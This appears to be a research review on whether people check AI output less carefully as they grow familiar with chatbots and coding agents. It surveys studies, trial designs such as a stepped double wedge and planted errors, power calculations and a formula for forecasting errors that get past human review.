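### Lost skill or less effort?

People can miss a fake because they can no longer recognize it or because they no longer look closely. A reminder might get them to look closely again, but it wouldn't restore a lost skill.

The three sessions took about two hours altogether, and participants discussed only 12 items with the chatbot. This seems unlikely to weaken an ability built over years of reading news. Reduced effort seems a more plausible explanation, especially since participants received $8 per session and a $3 bonus for finishing all three, with no reported reward for accuracy.

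Rani and colleagues note that the decline was smaller at the start of sessions, and infer that people partly recovered between them. That would fit tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot better than a lasting loss of skill. But the difference between the two declines is itself uncertain. Each has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so if they are independent, the difference is

$$15.3 - 6.8 = 8.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{4.3^2 + 4.3^2} \approx 8.5 \pm 12 \text{ points}.$$

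People may therefore have recovered a lot or not at all. Paying participants for correct answers in a final test would help settle the question. If their accuracy returned to its original level, they could still spot the fakes but hadn't been trying.

The conversations provide some evidence about checking. Using lists of keywords, the researchers found that expressions of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month. Questions to the chatbot rose from 12.8% to 17.7% and then fell to 15.6%. People were therefore questioning the chatbot at least as much at the end as at the beginning, although the paper describes a shift from active questioning to passive agreement. Agreeing more was also reasonable, since the chatbot was nearly always right. The keyword counts are crude because "true" counts as agreement even in "How do you know that's true?"

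The researchers also sorted people by how their written comments changed. Of the 67 participants, they labeled 14 "dependency developers" and eight "growing skeptics", but they quote the same participant, who reported being "fairly passive", as an example of both. Another 18 came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them. MIT News reports that these people felt they were improving even as their performance declined, but the decline is an average for all 67, so some of the 18 may have improved.

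Rani and colleagues suggest that chatbots could protect people's skills by asking guiding questions instead of giving answers. Guiding questions correlated with better detection of fakes after the conversation (r = 0.29), but more strongly with better detection before it (r = 0.46). People who were already good at spotting fakes may therefore have had more of these conversations.

### Second thoughts about an answer

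People's opinion of a chatbot's answer can change after the conversation ends. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in eight people over two weeks of their normal chatbot use. A browser extension prompted them to rate answers on subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. It prompted them to rate an answer again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about a trip. The extension recorded 182 conversations, and people rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

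| Rating | Changed | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Every rating moved mostly in the unfavorable direction, but of the five ratings the researchers tested, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045). The clarity result shows how little independent evidence there is. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would almost never happen by chance if they were independent, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. The same test gives this value when four people all change in the same direction, so the analysis probably used one average per person, and only four of those averages changed. People who start near the top of a five-point scale also have more room to go down than up.

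The individual cases are more informative. One participant asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently emailed the answer to colleagues. One of them replied that the policy had been repealed, and the participant confirmed this from another source. If the participant hadn't gone back to the chat, its log would contain only an answer that nobody questioned. The later rating records that the answer was wrong, and the interview adds that a colleague caught the error.

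Another participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, consulted several research papers, and then raised their rating of the answer. Someone who saw only the chat log would think this person was less careful than they were.

Delayed ratings also have limitations. The extension could ask for a delayed rating only when a matching email arrived, and it missed conversations on phones. If a user never discovers a mistake, the second rating will be as high as the first. Being asked may also change people's behavior. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the chatbot's praise.

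The study doesn't show whether people who lowered a rating checked the next answer more carefully. All eight had used chatbots for at least a year, so it also can't show how their checking had developed since they were beginners.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where a chatbot answered half of the questions wrongly, most of the variation in checking was between people. After adjusting for trust and several other factors, the researchers' model gives a between-person variance of 28.5 in the log-odds of opening a non-AI page. A logistic model assigns $\pi^2/3$ to the remaining variation from one decision to the next, so the share that lies between people is

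$$\frac{28.5}{28.5 + \pi^2/3} \approx 0.90.$$

The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people opened another page. They were more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but the strongest predictor was trust in chatbots, and people with more trust checked less.

Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so their checking may have partly influenced the trust that Yazan and colleagues treat as an attitude people brought with them. People who checked could have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong and might then have trusted chatbots less, while those who never checked would have had less reason to lower their rating. Asking about trust before the task would have avoided this problem.

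The experiment took about 20 minutes, too short to show whether a person who checks everything today will still do so in six months. The researchers also removed some people who put in little effort, including any who agreed with every answer and finished in under five minutes, so the real share of people who never check may be higher than in their sample.

People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, gave more accurate answers overall. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with other AI tools can be a good strategy, but the association may not be causal. When the same person opened more AI pages than usual for a question, they were no more likely to get it right. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at searching or more motivated. But people may also open extra pages when a question is hard, which could hide a real benefit.

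The association was also weakest when the chatbot was wrong, which is when checking matters most. When the chatbot was right, people who consulted more AI sources were more likely to accept its answer. When it was wrong, neither consulting AI sources nor consulting ordinary web pages reliably predicted whether people got the question right. Knowing more about how chatbots work did predict this, but not how often people checked.

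Ordinary web search would probably help more with checking questions that have a clear answer on the first page of results than it did here. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and usually took the chatbot's wrong answer from the most common misleading search result. For example, the chatbot might say that French Guiana has the most forest per person of any country, and many web pages would seem to confirm it. But French Guiana is a French territory, and the correct answer at the time was Suriname.

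The researchers also randomly assigned people to a neutral version of the chatbot or a warm one that used emojis and enthusiastic phrases. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one, although the researchers detected no drop in checking. A change in a chatbot's tone could therefore lower the catch rate while the checking rate stayed the same. If a company made its chatbot friendlier halfway through a long study, users could appear to have become complacent.

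### Students over a semester

University courses seem well suited to longer studies because the same people do similar work for months. Geng and colleagues surveyed students in a Boston University engineering course at the start and end of the spring 2026 semester, and asked both times how they checked AI answers. Of the 105 students in the analysis, 94 completed both surveys.

The share of students who had never used AI for the course fell from 33% to 6%, which means many of those describing their habits in the second survey were new to using it. At the start, 45 of 100 students described trying a problem themselves before turning to AI, and 36 of 99 did at the end. The number who described having AI guide them step by step rose from 7 to 20. Students who work this way have no solution of their own to compare with the AI's, which may make mistakes harder to notice. Three language models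 sorted the descriptions into categories and a fourth settled disagreements, but no human coders checked a sample.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys run over six months at a German university campus. The researchers asked people whether they could prove that ChatGPT's answers to mathematical problems were correct, not whether they had actually checked them. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined, so any change in the results could be due to the change in participants.

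Students nearly always say they check AI answers. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), no more than 8% of those who used AI for any assignment reported skipping verification. Students most often checked by reasoning through the answer themselves. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) found that 91.6% of students endorsed verification, but they reported less improvement in judging whether an output was accurate.

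Some students became more careful with experience. One student in that study had received made-up references from a chatbot, and now asks for a link to each paper and checks that it exists. In earlier research on a textbook chatbot, cited by Geng and colleagues, students who pasted in whole problems often found the answers unreliable and began asking about methods and concepts instead. Familiarity may therefore make people more careful when errors are easy to discover, and less careful when errors stay hidden.

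Ryser and colleagues recommend comparing survey answers like these with chat logs. In a course, researchers could also check whether the chatbot was right, because the teachers know the correct answers. Geng and colleagues cite a semester-long collection of 16,851 conversations between students and ChatGPT. If researchers matched conversations like these with the students' homework, they could count how often students submitted a wrong answer from the chatbot and see whether this became more common between the first assignment and the last.

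## What the cases share, and how to isolate the effect of familiarity

None of the studies so far can show how familiarity alone changes people's checking, but they fall short in different ways. The table compares ten of them. "No" under "Fixed AI?" means the researchers could not control changes to the product during the study.

| Study | What researchers counted | Time span | Same people early and late? | Fixed AI? | Known errors? | Change |
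|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicke and Tomlinson, Bing Copilot | Habits of use, not checking | Up to 6 months | Yes | No | No | Small |
| Anthropic, Claude Code by tenure | Auto-approve and interruptions | Up to 5 months | Partly | No | No | Both up |
| Anthropic, planted command | Refusals of a dangerous command | One session | No | Yes, in effect | Yes | Down |
| Sergeyuk and colleagues, code editors | Deletions | 2 years | Yes | No | No | Up |
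| He and colleagues, code review | Share of changes with human review | 28 months | Partly | No | No | Down |
| Pew Research Center, Google | Clicks on a summary's sources | 1 month | No | No | No | No trend reported |
| Sanmark and colleagues, AI scribe | Editing time and unedited notes | Up to 18 months | Yes | No | No | Flat |
| Taylor and colleagues, AI scribe | Share of words changed | 2 months | No | No | In a separate sample | No trend reported |
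| *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* | Accuracy without AI | 4 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the AI made none | Down |
| Yazan and colleagues, chatbot answers | Pages opened to check | 20 minutes | No | Yes | Yes | No trend reported |

### Rising counts and falling shares

The direction of change depends heavily on what researchers counted. Programmers deleted more code over time, experienced Claude Code users interrupted more turns, and clinicians spent about as long editing their notes as before. All three are things people do to AI output once they have it. By contrast, programmers reviewed a smaller share of their colleagues' code changes, and testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session.

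These results can all be true because when AI produces more work, people can correct more of it than before and still leave a larger share unread. This happened with code review at the company He and colleagues studied.

The planted-command experiment and the Swedish scribe study are harder to reconcile. Testers' refusals fell by more than two-thirds within a session, while clinicians' editing barely changed over many months. Attention may recover overnight, or clinicians may take more care over notes they have to sign than testers take over a stranger's code. Clinicians could also be catching fewer mistakes while editing about as much as before.

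The Copilot and scribe studies best follow individuals from their first use, and both found little change. This is some evidence against a large, steady drift in how people handle AI output. But the Copilot study didn't measure checking, and the clearest decline came from the experiment that measured the catch rate most directly.

No study followed the same people for months, kept the AI the same and identified which of its outputs were wrong. The headline study came closest, but it included no AI mistakes for participants to catch.

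A study with all these features would still need a comparison group. Over six months people get better at their jobs, take on harder work or become busier, and any of these could change how many errors they catch. To isolate the effect of familiarity, a researcher has to compare people who have used the tool for months with similar people who are just starting.

### Four effects of an AI tool

Wang and Baiocchi worked out how to make that comparison. They consider people who make a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. For each decision, a computer either shows or hides an algorithm's recommendation. How well the person decides can depend on whether they see the recommendation now and on how often they have seen one before.

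Let $Y_t(\text{past}, \text{now})$ be the average quality of people's decisions at time $t$. "Past" is 1 if they had the algorithm's help with every earlier decision and 0 if they never had it. "Now" is 1 if they have help with this decision and 0 if they don't. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which in this simplified notation are:

| Effect | Who is compared with whom at time $t$ | Formula |
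|---|---|---|
| Global, $\tau_t$ | People who always had help, with people who never did | $Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ |
| Immediate, $\delta_t$ | People getting help for the first time, with people who never had it | $Y_t(0,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ |
| Habituation, $\Delta_t$ | People who always had help, with people getting it for the first time | $Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,1)$ |
| Skilling, $\lambda_t$ | People who have just lost help, with people who never had it | $Y_t(1,0) - Y_t(0,0)$ |

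Suppose that in the sixth month of a trial, people make the following shares of decisions correctly (the numbers are invented).

| | No help now | Help now |
|---|---|---|
| **Never had help before** | 70% | 82% |
| **Always had help before** | 66% | 76% |

The immediate effect is +12 points (82 − 70) and the habituation effect is −6 (76 − 82). The skilling effect is −4 (66 − 70), so people who have relied on the tool now do worse without it than people who never had it. The global effect is +6 (76 − 70). It is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the score of the first-time users cancels out:

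$$\tau_t = \underbrace{Y_t(0,1) - Y_t(0,0)}_{\delta_t\,=\,+12} + \underbrace{Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,1)}_{\Delta_t\,=\,-6} = +6.$$

A hospital that tested this tool only on people new to it would expect a gain of 12 points, twice what it would get from experienced users. Switching the tool off for a day in month six would also overstate the gain. Accuracy would drop from 76% to 66%, so the tool would seem to add 10 points, but four of those points are due to the skilling effect.

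All four scores come from the same month, which matters because the value of a tool to a first-time user can itself change. Wang and Baiocchi write the change in the global effect since the start as

$$\tau_t - \tau_1 = (\delta_t - \delta_1) + \Delta_t.$$

Suppose the tool improved beginners' decisions by 9 points in the first month and by 12 in the sixth, because the later cases were harder to judge unaided. If habituation reduced the sixth-month gain by 6 points, the overall effect would fall from +9 to +6. A researcher who compared only those two figures would see a loss of just 3 points.

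Wang and Baiocchi also use the signs of the effects to suggest what to do. If a tool harms decisions at first and helps later, they recommend realistic practice before people use it on actual cases. If it helps at first and the benefit shrinks, they suggest regular retraining, or showing recommendations only where people are likely to find them useful. But the signs alone aren't enough to tell why an effect changes. A benefit can shrink because people follow every recommendation or because they have begun to ignore them all, so Wang and Baiocchi advise interviewing people to find out which.

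Of the four effects, only the habituation effect carries over directly to checking, because it compares two groups who both have the tool. A person without AI has no AI output to check, so a checking rate or catch rate has no value in the left-hand column of the example. The global, immediate and skilling effects are therefore undefined for these measures.

The skilling effect still matters for catch rates, because people need their own skill to recognize a mistake. It is easy to confuse with a change over time. For example, unaided accuracy fell in the headline study, but this fall is not an estimate of the skilling effect because the study had no group without AI.

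The skilling effect can also be negative even when both groups improve. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with or without access to AI, then alone again. From the first solo round to the second, those without AI gained 1.95 correct answers per minute and those with cheap AI help gained 1.32. A study of only the AI users would have found that they learned, but would have missed that they gained about 0.6 fewer correct answers per minute than people without AI. The evidence is weak, since the difference passed only a lenient one-sided test (p < 0.10).

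The high school trial mentioned earlier is stronger. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, among about 1,000 students, those who practiced with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam than students without AI. The tutor version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127% without a detectable deficit on the exam.

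### Starting and stopping at staggered times

To estimate all four effects at once, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. It randomly assigns people to have the tool throughout, never have it, get it at staggered times, or begin with it and lose it at staggered times. With four periods, there are eight groups. The last column shows the group sizes for a trial of 1,000 people, calculated with their formula, which minimizes the worst-case error across the four effects.

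| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – | 178 |
| Start in 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | 120 |
| Start in 3 | – | – | AI | AI | 127 |
| Start in 4 | – | – | – | AI | 145 |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | 149 |
| Stop in 2 | AI | – | – | – | 85 |
| Stop in 3 | AI | AI | – | – | 91 |
| Stop in 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | 105 |

In period 3, 254 people have had AI in every period so far, counting both the "always" group and those who will stop in period 4. Another 323 have never had it, 127 are first-time users, and 91 have just lost it. The four effects for that period are differences between these groups' average scores. The "never" group is the largest because three of the four effects use it as the baseline.

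This design estimates the global effect less precisely than an ordinary trial, which would give half the people AI throughout and the other half none. By period 4, only 327 of the 1,000 people contribute to the estimate, whereas the ordinary trial would use everyone. Wang and Baiocchi accept that a small trial may do better with the ordinary design, but that design can't separate habituation from the immediate effect.

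Staggered starts also let a study of checking compare people with different amounts of AI experience on the same date. In period 4, people in the "always" group have had AI for three earlier periods, those who started in period 2 for two, those who started in period 3 for one, and those just starting for none. Comparing them shows how checking varies with tenure. Ordinary logs can't fully separate the effects of tenure, starting date and calendar time. Here starting periods were assigned at random, so the groups should differ only in their experience.

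### Why not randomize each decision?

A simpler trial would show the recommendation for a random half of each doctor's patients and hide it for the rest. Each doctor then serves as their own comparison, which makes the result more precise. But if doctors adapt, each one gets only partly used to the tool, and that affects their decisions both with and without it.

In the invented example, suppose half exposure has half the effect of full exposure. Doctors would get 79% of decisions right with the tool, midway between 82% and 76%, and 68% without it, midway between 70% and 66%. The trial would report a benefit of 11 points. If the hospital then gave everyone the tool all the time, the benefit would be 6 points, from 70% to 76%. Adding more patients to the trial wouldn't reduce this error, because it doesn't come from chance.

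Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of this error for three kinds of adaptation. For growing automation bias, in a long trial, it approaches

$$-(1-p)(2a-1)\beta,$$

where $p$ is the share of decisions with AI help, $a$ is the algorithm's accuracy, and $\beta$ is how much constant exposure raises the chance that a person follows the recommendation. With $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the trial would understate the tool's benefit by 6 points.

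The error is an understatement because the model assumes people disagree with the algorithm as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Automation bias makes them follow it more, which then improves their decisions whenever the algorithm does better than a coin toss. The assumption about disagreement doesn't fit someone who used to catch mistakes and has stopped looking, but the more general result doesn't depend on it. If decisions get steadily better or steadily worse with exposure, randomizing each decision gives a biased estimate of the global effect.

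The error can go the other way too. In their model of alert fatigue, people follow the algorithm less after each mistake it makes, so the trial overstates the benefit. With calibrated reliance, where people learn when to follow the algorithm, the trial understates the benefit no matter how accurate the algorithm is.

Randomizing each decision can still be the better choice when adaptation is weak or the trial is small, because its bias may add less error than the extra noise of a stepped design. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the stepped design had the smaller overall error only with about 175 people or more when $\beta$ was 0.2, and about 3,700 or more when $\beta$ was 0.05.

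Few trials are anywhere near that size. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026, and the median trial had 89 people who made 28 decisions each. In every trial, at least one person used the algorithm more than once, but researchers in only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or lasted after they took it away. An AI tool did the initial sorting and one of the two authors corrected it, so the count may be slightly off. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used made-up cases, where people have less time to get used to an algorithm.

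### Adapting the design to chatbots

As Wang and Baiocchi say, this method mostly doesn't apply to chatbots. Their algorithm gives one recommendation per decision and never changes. A chatbot writes long answers that depend on how the user asks, and it may adapt to the user while the user adapts to it. Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the person either stops the error or doesn't, however long the answer is.

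The company would also have to keep a version of the chatbot fixed for some users, with the same model, interface and search tools, and with any memory of past conversations switched off. Otherwise the chatbot a person uses in month six would differ from the one a newcomer gets.

Since only the habituation effect applies to a catch rate, no participant would need to lose access to the chatbot partway through. In a basic trial, researchers could enroll everyone on the same day and randomly assign them to four groups.

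| Group | Starts using the chatbot | Version | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Month 6 | Fixed | Month 6 only |
| Long-term users | Month 1 | Fixed | Month 6 only |
| Long-term users with earlier errors | Month 1 | Fixed | Every month |
| Long-term users with updates | Month 1 | Updated as usual | Month 6 only |

The gap in catch rates between the newcomers and the plain long-term users would be the effect of familiarity. The group with updates would show whether people grow less watchful when the chatbot improves. The group with monthly errors would show whether planting errors changes how people check. It would also track each person's catch rate over time, which could reveal changes that cancel out in the average.

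Most of the "newcomers" will have used other chatbots before, and may keep using them while they wait. The trial would then measure familiarity with one product rather than with AI in general, and would probably understate the effect. An employer introducing a specialized tool, such as one that reviews contracts, could run a better trial. Employers often introduce software one department at a time anyway, and could randomize the order.

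#### Making the errors comparable

A planted error in a chatbot's answer might be a wrong year in a summary of a document the user has uploaded. The researchers would need to test a large pool of such errors for difficulty beforehand, then draw from it at random for every group and month. If the errors in month six happened to be harder to spot, catch rates would fall in the monthly group even if people checked as carefully as before.

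Researchers should also vary where in a session an error appears. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start, so a study that planted errors only early in sessions might miss most of the decline. A study that ignored the position of errors could mistake the effect of longer sessions for a lasting change in how people check. Including correct statements that look as doubtful as the errors would show whether people had become worse at spotting errors or only less willing to object.

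Researchers must decide what counts as catching an error. Correcting it in the chat counts, as does removing it before sending the text. But people also check on their phones or ask a colleague, which the logs may not show. A trial could combine the logs with delayed questions like those of Gebreegziabher and colleagues, whose participants sometimes remained unsure even after consulting other chatbots, websites or people. However, the questions might prompt people to check.

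#### Following the people who leave

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but survivorship could still distort the comparison, because the long-term users have had five months to give up on the chatbot and the newcomers haven't. Epidemiologists call a version of this the healthy worker survivor effect. Workers who fall ill tend to leave a hazardous job, so those with the longest exposure can look surprisingly healthy. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a framework for studying how AI use changes people, cites work on how to correct for this effect.

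People also stop using a chatbot for some tasks while keeping it for others. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of sustained chatbot use, 22 participants had done this, and having to verify the answers was one of the reasons. Someone who stops asking for legal information because the answers need too much checking will appear in the log as checking less, even though they may be making fewer mistakes than before.

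The researchers should therefore keep in touch with everyone they assigned, including those who quit. In month six, they could pay all of them to review the same AI-written drafts containing errors. Such a test is artificial, and people may try harder than usual, but it gives a catch rate for everyone. The researchers could also compare the early catch rates of people who later left with those of people who stayed, at least in the group that received errors every month.

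#### Recording the tasks

Catch rates depend on the work, so the researchers need to know what each answer was for. They could plant errors only in a task that recurs all year, such as meeting summaries, so that they compare the same kind of work over time. But people may also hand over harder work because they have come to trust the tool, and comparing only one kind of task would miss that part of the effect. It makes sense to report both the catch rate on a standard task, which is closer to a measure of attention, and the catch rate across everything people use the chatbot for, which is closer to the risk they run.

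### How many planted errors?

Suppose newcomers catch 30% of planted errors and long-term users catch 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8]}{(0.3 - 0.2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.37}{0.01} \approx 290$$

planted errors, or 580 in all. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, as they would be if each person saw only one. Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been enough.

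Showing each person several errors reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because careful people tend to catch most of them and careless people only a few. If each person sees $m$ errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results on any two of them, the total number of errors has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With four errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so each group needs about 464 errors, or 116 people. With a correlation of 0.5, each group needs about 181 people. The higher figure may be more realistic, since Yazan and colleagues found that most of the variation in checking was between people.

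Other requirements increase the number of people needed. If 40% of people stop using the chatbot before month six, a group has to start with 193 people to end with 116, so four groups need 772. Smaller changes require much more data to detect. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 independent errors per group, more than four times as many, although a five-point fall could matter a great deal across millions of users.

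These numbers are large for a university laboratory but small for a company with a popular chatbot, which also controls which version people get. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Similar partnerships could give independent researchers a say in such a trial, although letting them put mistakes in a chatbot's answers is a much bigger step than letting them study how people use it.

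### Consent, and the risk of putting people on guard

Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own at stake, but ordinary users ask about their own work, health and money. Researchers would have to avoid planting errors in answers to medical, legal and financial questions, and correct each planted error before it could do damage, for instance as soon as the user copies the text. But some people check an answer only after pasting it into their own document, and the trial would count them as having missed the error.

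Planted errors can also harm people who haven't agreed to be in any study. A user might email an error to colleagues, as one of Gebreegziabher and colleagues' participants did with an outdated answer, and a correction shown only to the user might then come too late.

Participants would need to agree beforehand to a study in which some answers may contain deliberate mistakes. This warning will make some of them more careful, perhaps for weeks. Everyone would sign up on the same day, so newcomers and long-term users would have heard the warning equally long ago. That keeps the comparison fairly even, but both groups' catch rates might be higher than those of people who weren't warned. The warning's effect may also fade faster for people who use the chatbot every day and never notice a mistake.

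Users also learn from each planted error, especially if the researchers point it out afterwards. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people skeptical of it later. For this reason, the proposed trial has one group of long-term users who see no planted errors until month six. If that group catches 20% of them and the group with monthly errors catches 28%, the monthly errors raised the catch rate by eight points. A study that planted errors every month for everyone would then have shown a decline from 30% to only 28%, instead of to 20%.

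People in the same office will talk about a strange mistake, and one person's discovery could make the whole team more careful. Wang and Baiocchi's basic method assumes that participants don't influence each other. If they do, researchers may have to assign whole teams or sites to a group. The trial would then need more people, because colleagues tend to resemble each other.

Researchers could avoid deception by auditing a sample of answers for the chatbot's own mistakes, then looking at what users did with them. Users would have no reason to become more vigilant, and the mistakes would be ones that people face in normal use. If 5% of answers contained a clear error, the auditors would have to examine about 5,800 answers per group to find 290 errors. They would also have to judge each answer without knowing what the user did. They would miss some of the subtle errors that users miss too,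 which would make the catch rate look higher than it is.

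## Forecasting how well people will oversee AI

A trial like this would take at least six months, and companies and hospitals have to decide before then how far to rely on people to catch AI mistakes. Those decisions depend on forecasts, even when nobody writes them down. A useful forecast predicts how many errors will get past people rather than how much people will check, because the number of missed errors can fall even as people check less, or rise with no change in checking.

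### Counting the errors that get through

Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that fall in outputs somebody checks, and $d$ the chance that a check finds the error. The number of undetected errors per 100 outputs is then

$$U = 100 \times e \times (1 - c \times d),$$

where $c \times d$ is the catch rate.

If people choose at random which outputs to check, $c$ equals the checking rate, and if they pick out the doubtful ones, $c$ is higher. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this kind of selection in an AI model that reviewed AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements. When the model could look up only one line, it picked the defective one 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. People may choose better or worse than the model did.

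Suppose that a company's chatbot improves over a year while its staff check less (the numbers are invented).

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, $e$ | 10% | 4% |
| Share of errors in checked outputs, $c$ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a check finds the error, $d$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Catch rate, $c \times d$ | 30% | 12% |
| Undetected errors per 100 outputs, $U$ | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The catch rate and the error rate have both fallen by more than half, and the fall in the error rate matters more here. If staff had kept catching 30% of errors, 2.8 errors per 100 outputs would have got through instead of 3.5. Once the error rate is below 7%, fewer errors get through than in the first year even if nobody checks the outputs.

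But people may also use a better chatbot more. If the staff go from 100 outputs a week to 300, the undetected errors rise from 7.0 a week to about 10.6. In this example, the total goes up if use more than roughly doubles.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Suppose that five of the chatbot's 10 errors per 100 outputs are obvious and people catch half of those, while the other five are subtle and people catch a tenth, for an overall catch rate of 30%. A new version then removes all the obvious errors and one subtle one. People still catch a tenth of the four that remain, so the catch rate drops to 10% and 3.6 errors per 100 outputs get through. These figures are close to those in the table, although people check just as they did before. Only a test with errors of constant difficulty would distinguish harder errors from a change in how people check.

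Errors can be harder to catch when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare, such as abnormal blood cells, more often say it isn't there and so miss more of the real cases. If checking AI answers works the same way, $d$ will tend to fall when $e$ does.

Some errors, including some omissions, have a $d$ close to zero however rare they are. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that in legal work, nothing in a draft points to a binding precedent that the AI missed, so the lawyer would have to redo the research to find it. Omissions are also hard to spot in medical notes.

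Errors can also become more expensive as people give AI more serious work. If an undetected error costs $100 on average in the first year and $250 in the second, the cost per 100 outputs rises from $700 to about $880, even though half as many errors get through. A forecast should therefore count expensive errors separately or weight each error by its cost.

### Why a curve by experience can't simply be extended

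Forecasters are often tempted to take a trend in users' average behavior and continue it. Suppose new users of a coding agent auto-approve everything in 20% of their sessions and veterans in 40%, roughly the two ends of Anthropic's curve for Claude Code. If veterans account for a share $v$ of all sessions, the average is

$$20\% + v \times 20\%.$$

When veterans' share of users grows from 10% to 50%, the average rises from 22% to 30%, even though nobody has changed. If that took a year, a straight line through the two figures would reach 46% two years later. But the average can't pass the veterans' own 40% unless somebody changes, and it would fall if many new users arrived.

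Extending the tenure curve instead of the calendar trend avoids this mistake but introduces others. The Claude Code curve stops at 750 sessions, and auto-approval could rise, level off or fall after that. Someone who takes three years to reach 750 sessions may also behave differently from the heavy users who got there in five months. People who start now also have better models and a different default than those users had.

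### Four rival expectations

People may grow more complacent over time, because each use without a problem makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Consistent with this, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that even the caution people feel after a recent failure fades quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

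People may instead learn where to look, checking less overall but concentrating on the outputs that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most damage. In the same coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Practice with the tasks may explain part of that improvement. The feedback was also better than most people get at work, where no one lists the errors they missed.

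Habits may also stay fixed after the first few sessions, as the Copilot and Swedish scribe data suggest. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides some support for this. It reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change.

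When people did change their ratings, they changed them almost as much as Bayesian updating would predict (a slope of 0.95, compared with 0.49 for all ratings). The slope is higher partly because it excludes unchanged ratings, and people may have left a rating unchanged only because they rounded or didn't bother to move the slider. Still, people's views of an AI may change in occasional jumps, which a smooth average would hide. The experiment measured stated beliefs over a short period, so it provides little evidence about checking habits over months.

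Lastly, automated checks may replace human ones. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a check at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The check works much like Claude Code's auto mode. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and gives the agent the reason for each block, so the agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking the user. Only about 7% of chats that use the check interrupt the user, and it is now the default for new users. A forecast would need to include how many dangerous actions the check misses, which Gomes and McPeak don't report.

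If an automated check stops a share $a$ of the errors before a person sees them, the formula becomes

$$U = 100 \times e \times (1 - a) \times (1 - c \times d),$$

where $c$ and $d$ now refer to the errors that remain. With $e$ at 4% and $a$ at 0.8, only 0.8 errors per 100 outputs would get through even if people checked nothing. But a check that stops an agent from deleting files won't notice that its code calculates a tax wrongly. For that kind of error $a$ may be zero, and human checking matters as much as before.

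The four expectations lead to different measurements.

| If this is right | Each person's checking rate | Catch rate on errors of constant difficulty | New and experienced users in the same month | Undetected errors if the AI itself doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency grows | Falls | Falls | Experienced users catch fewer | Rise |
| People learn where to look | Falls | Holds or rises | Experienced users catch as many or more | Hold or fall |
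| Habits stay fixed | Flat after the first sessions | Flat | Little difference | Flat |
| Automated checks take over | Drops when the product changes | Falls for people, but may rise for people and software together | Little difference | Depend on the automated check |

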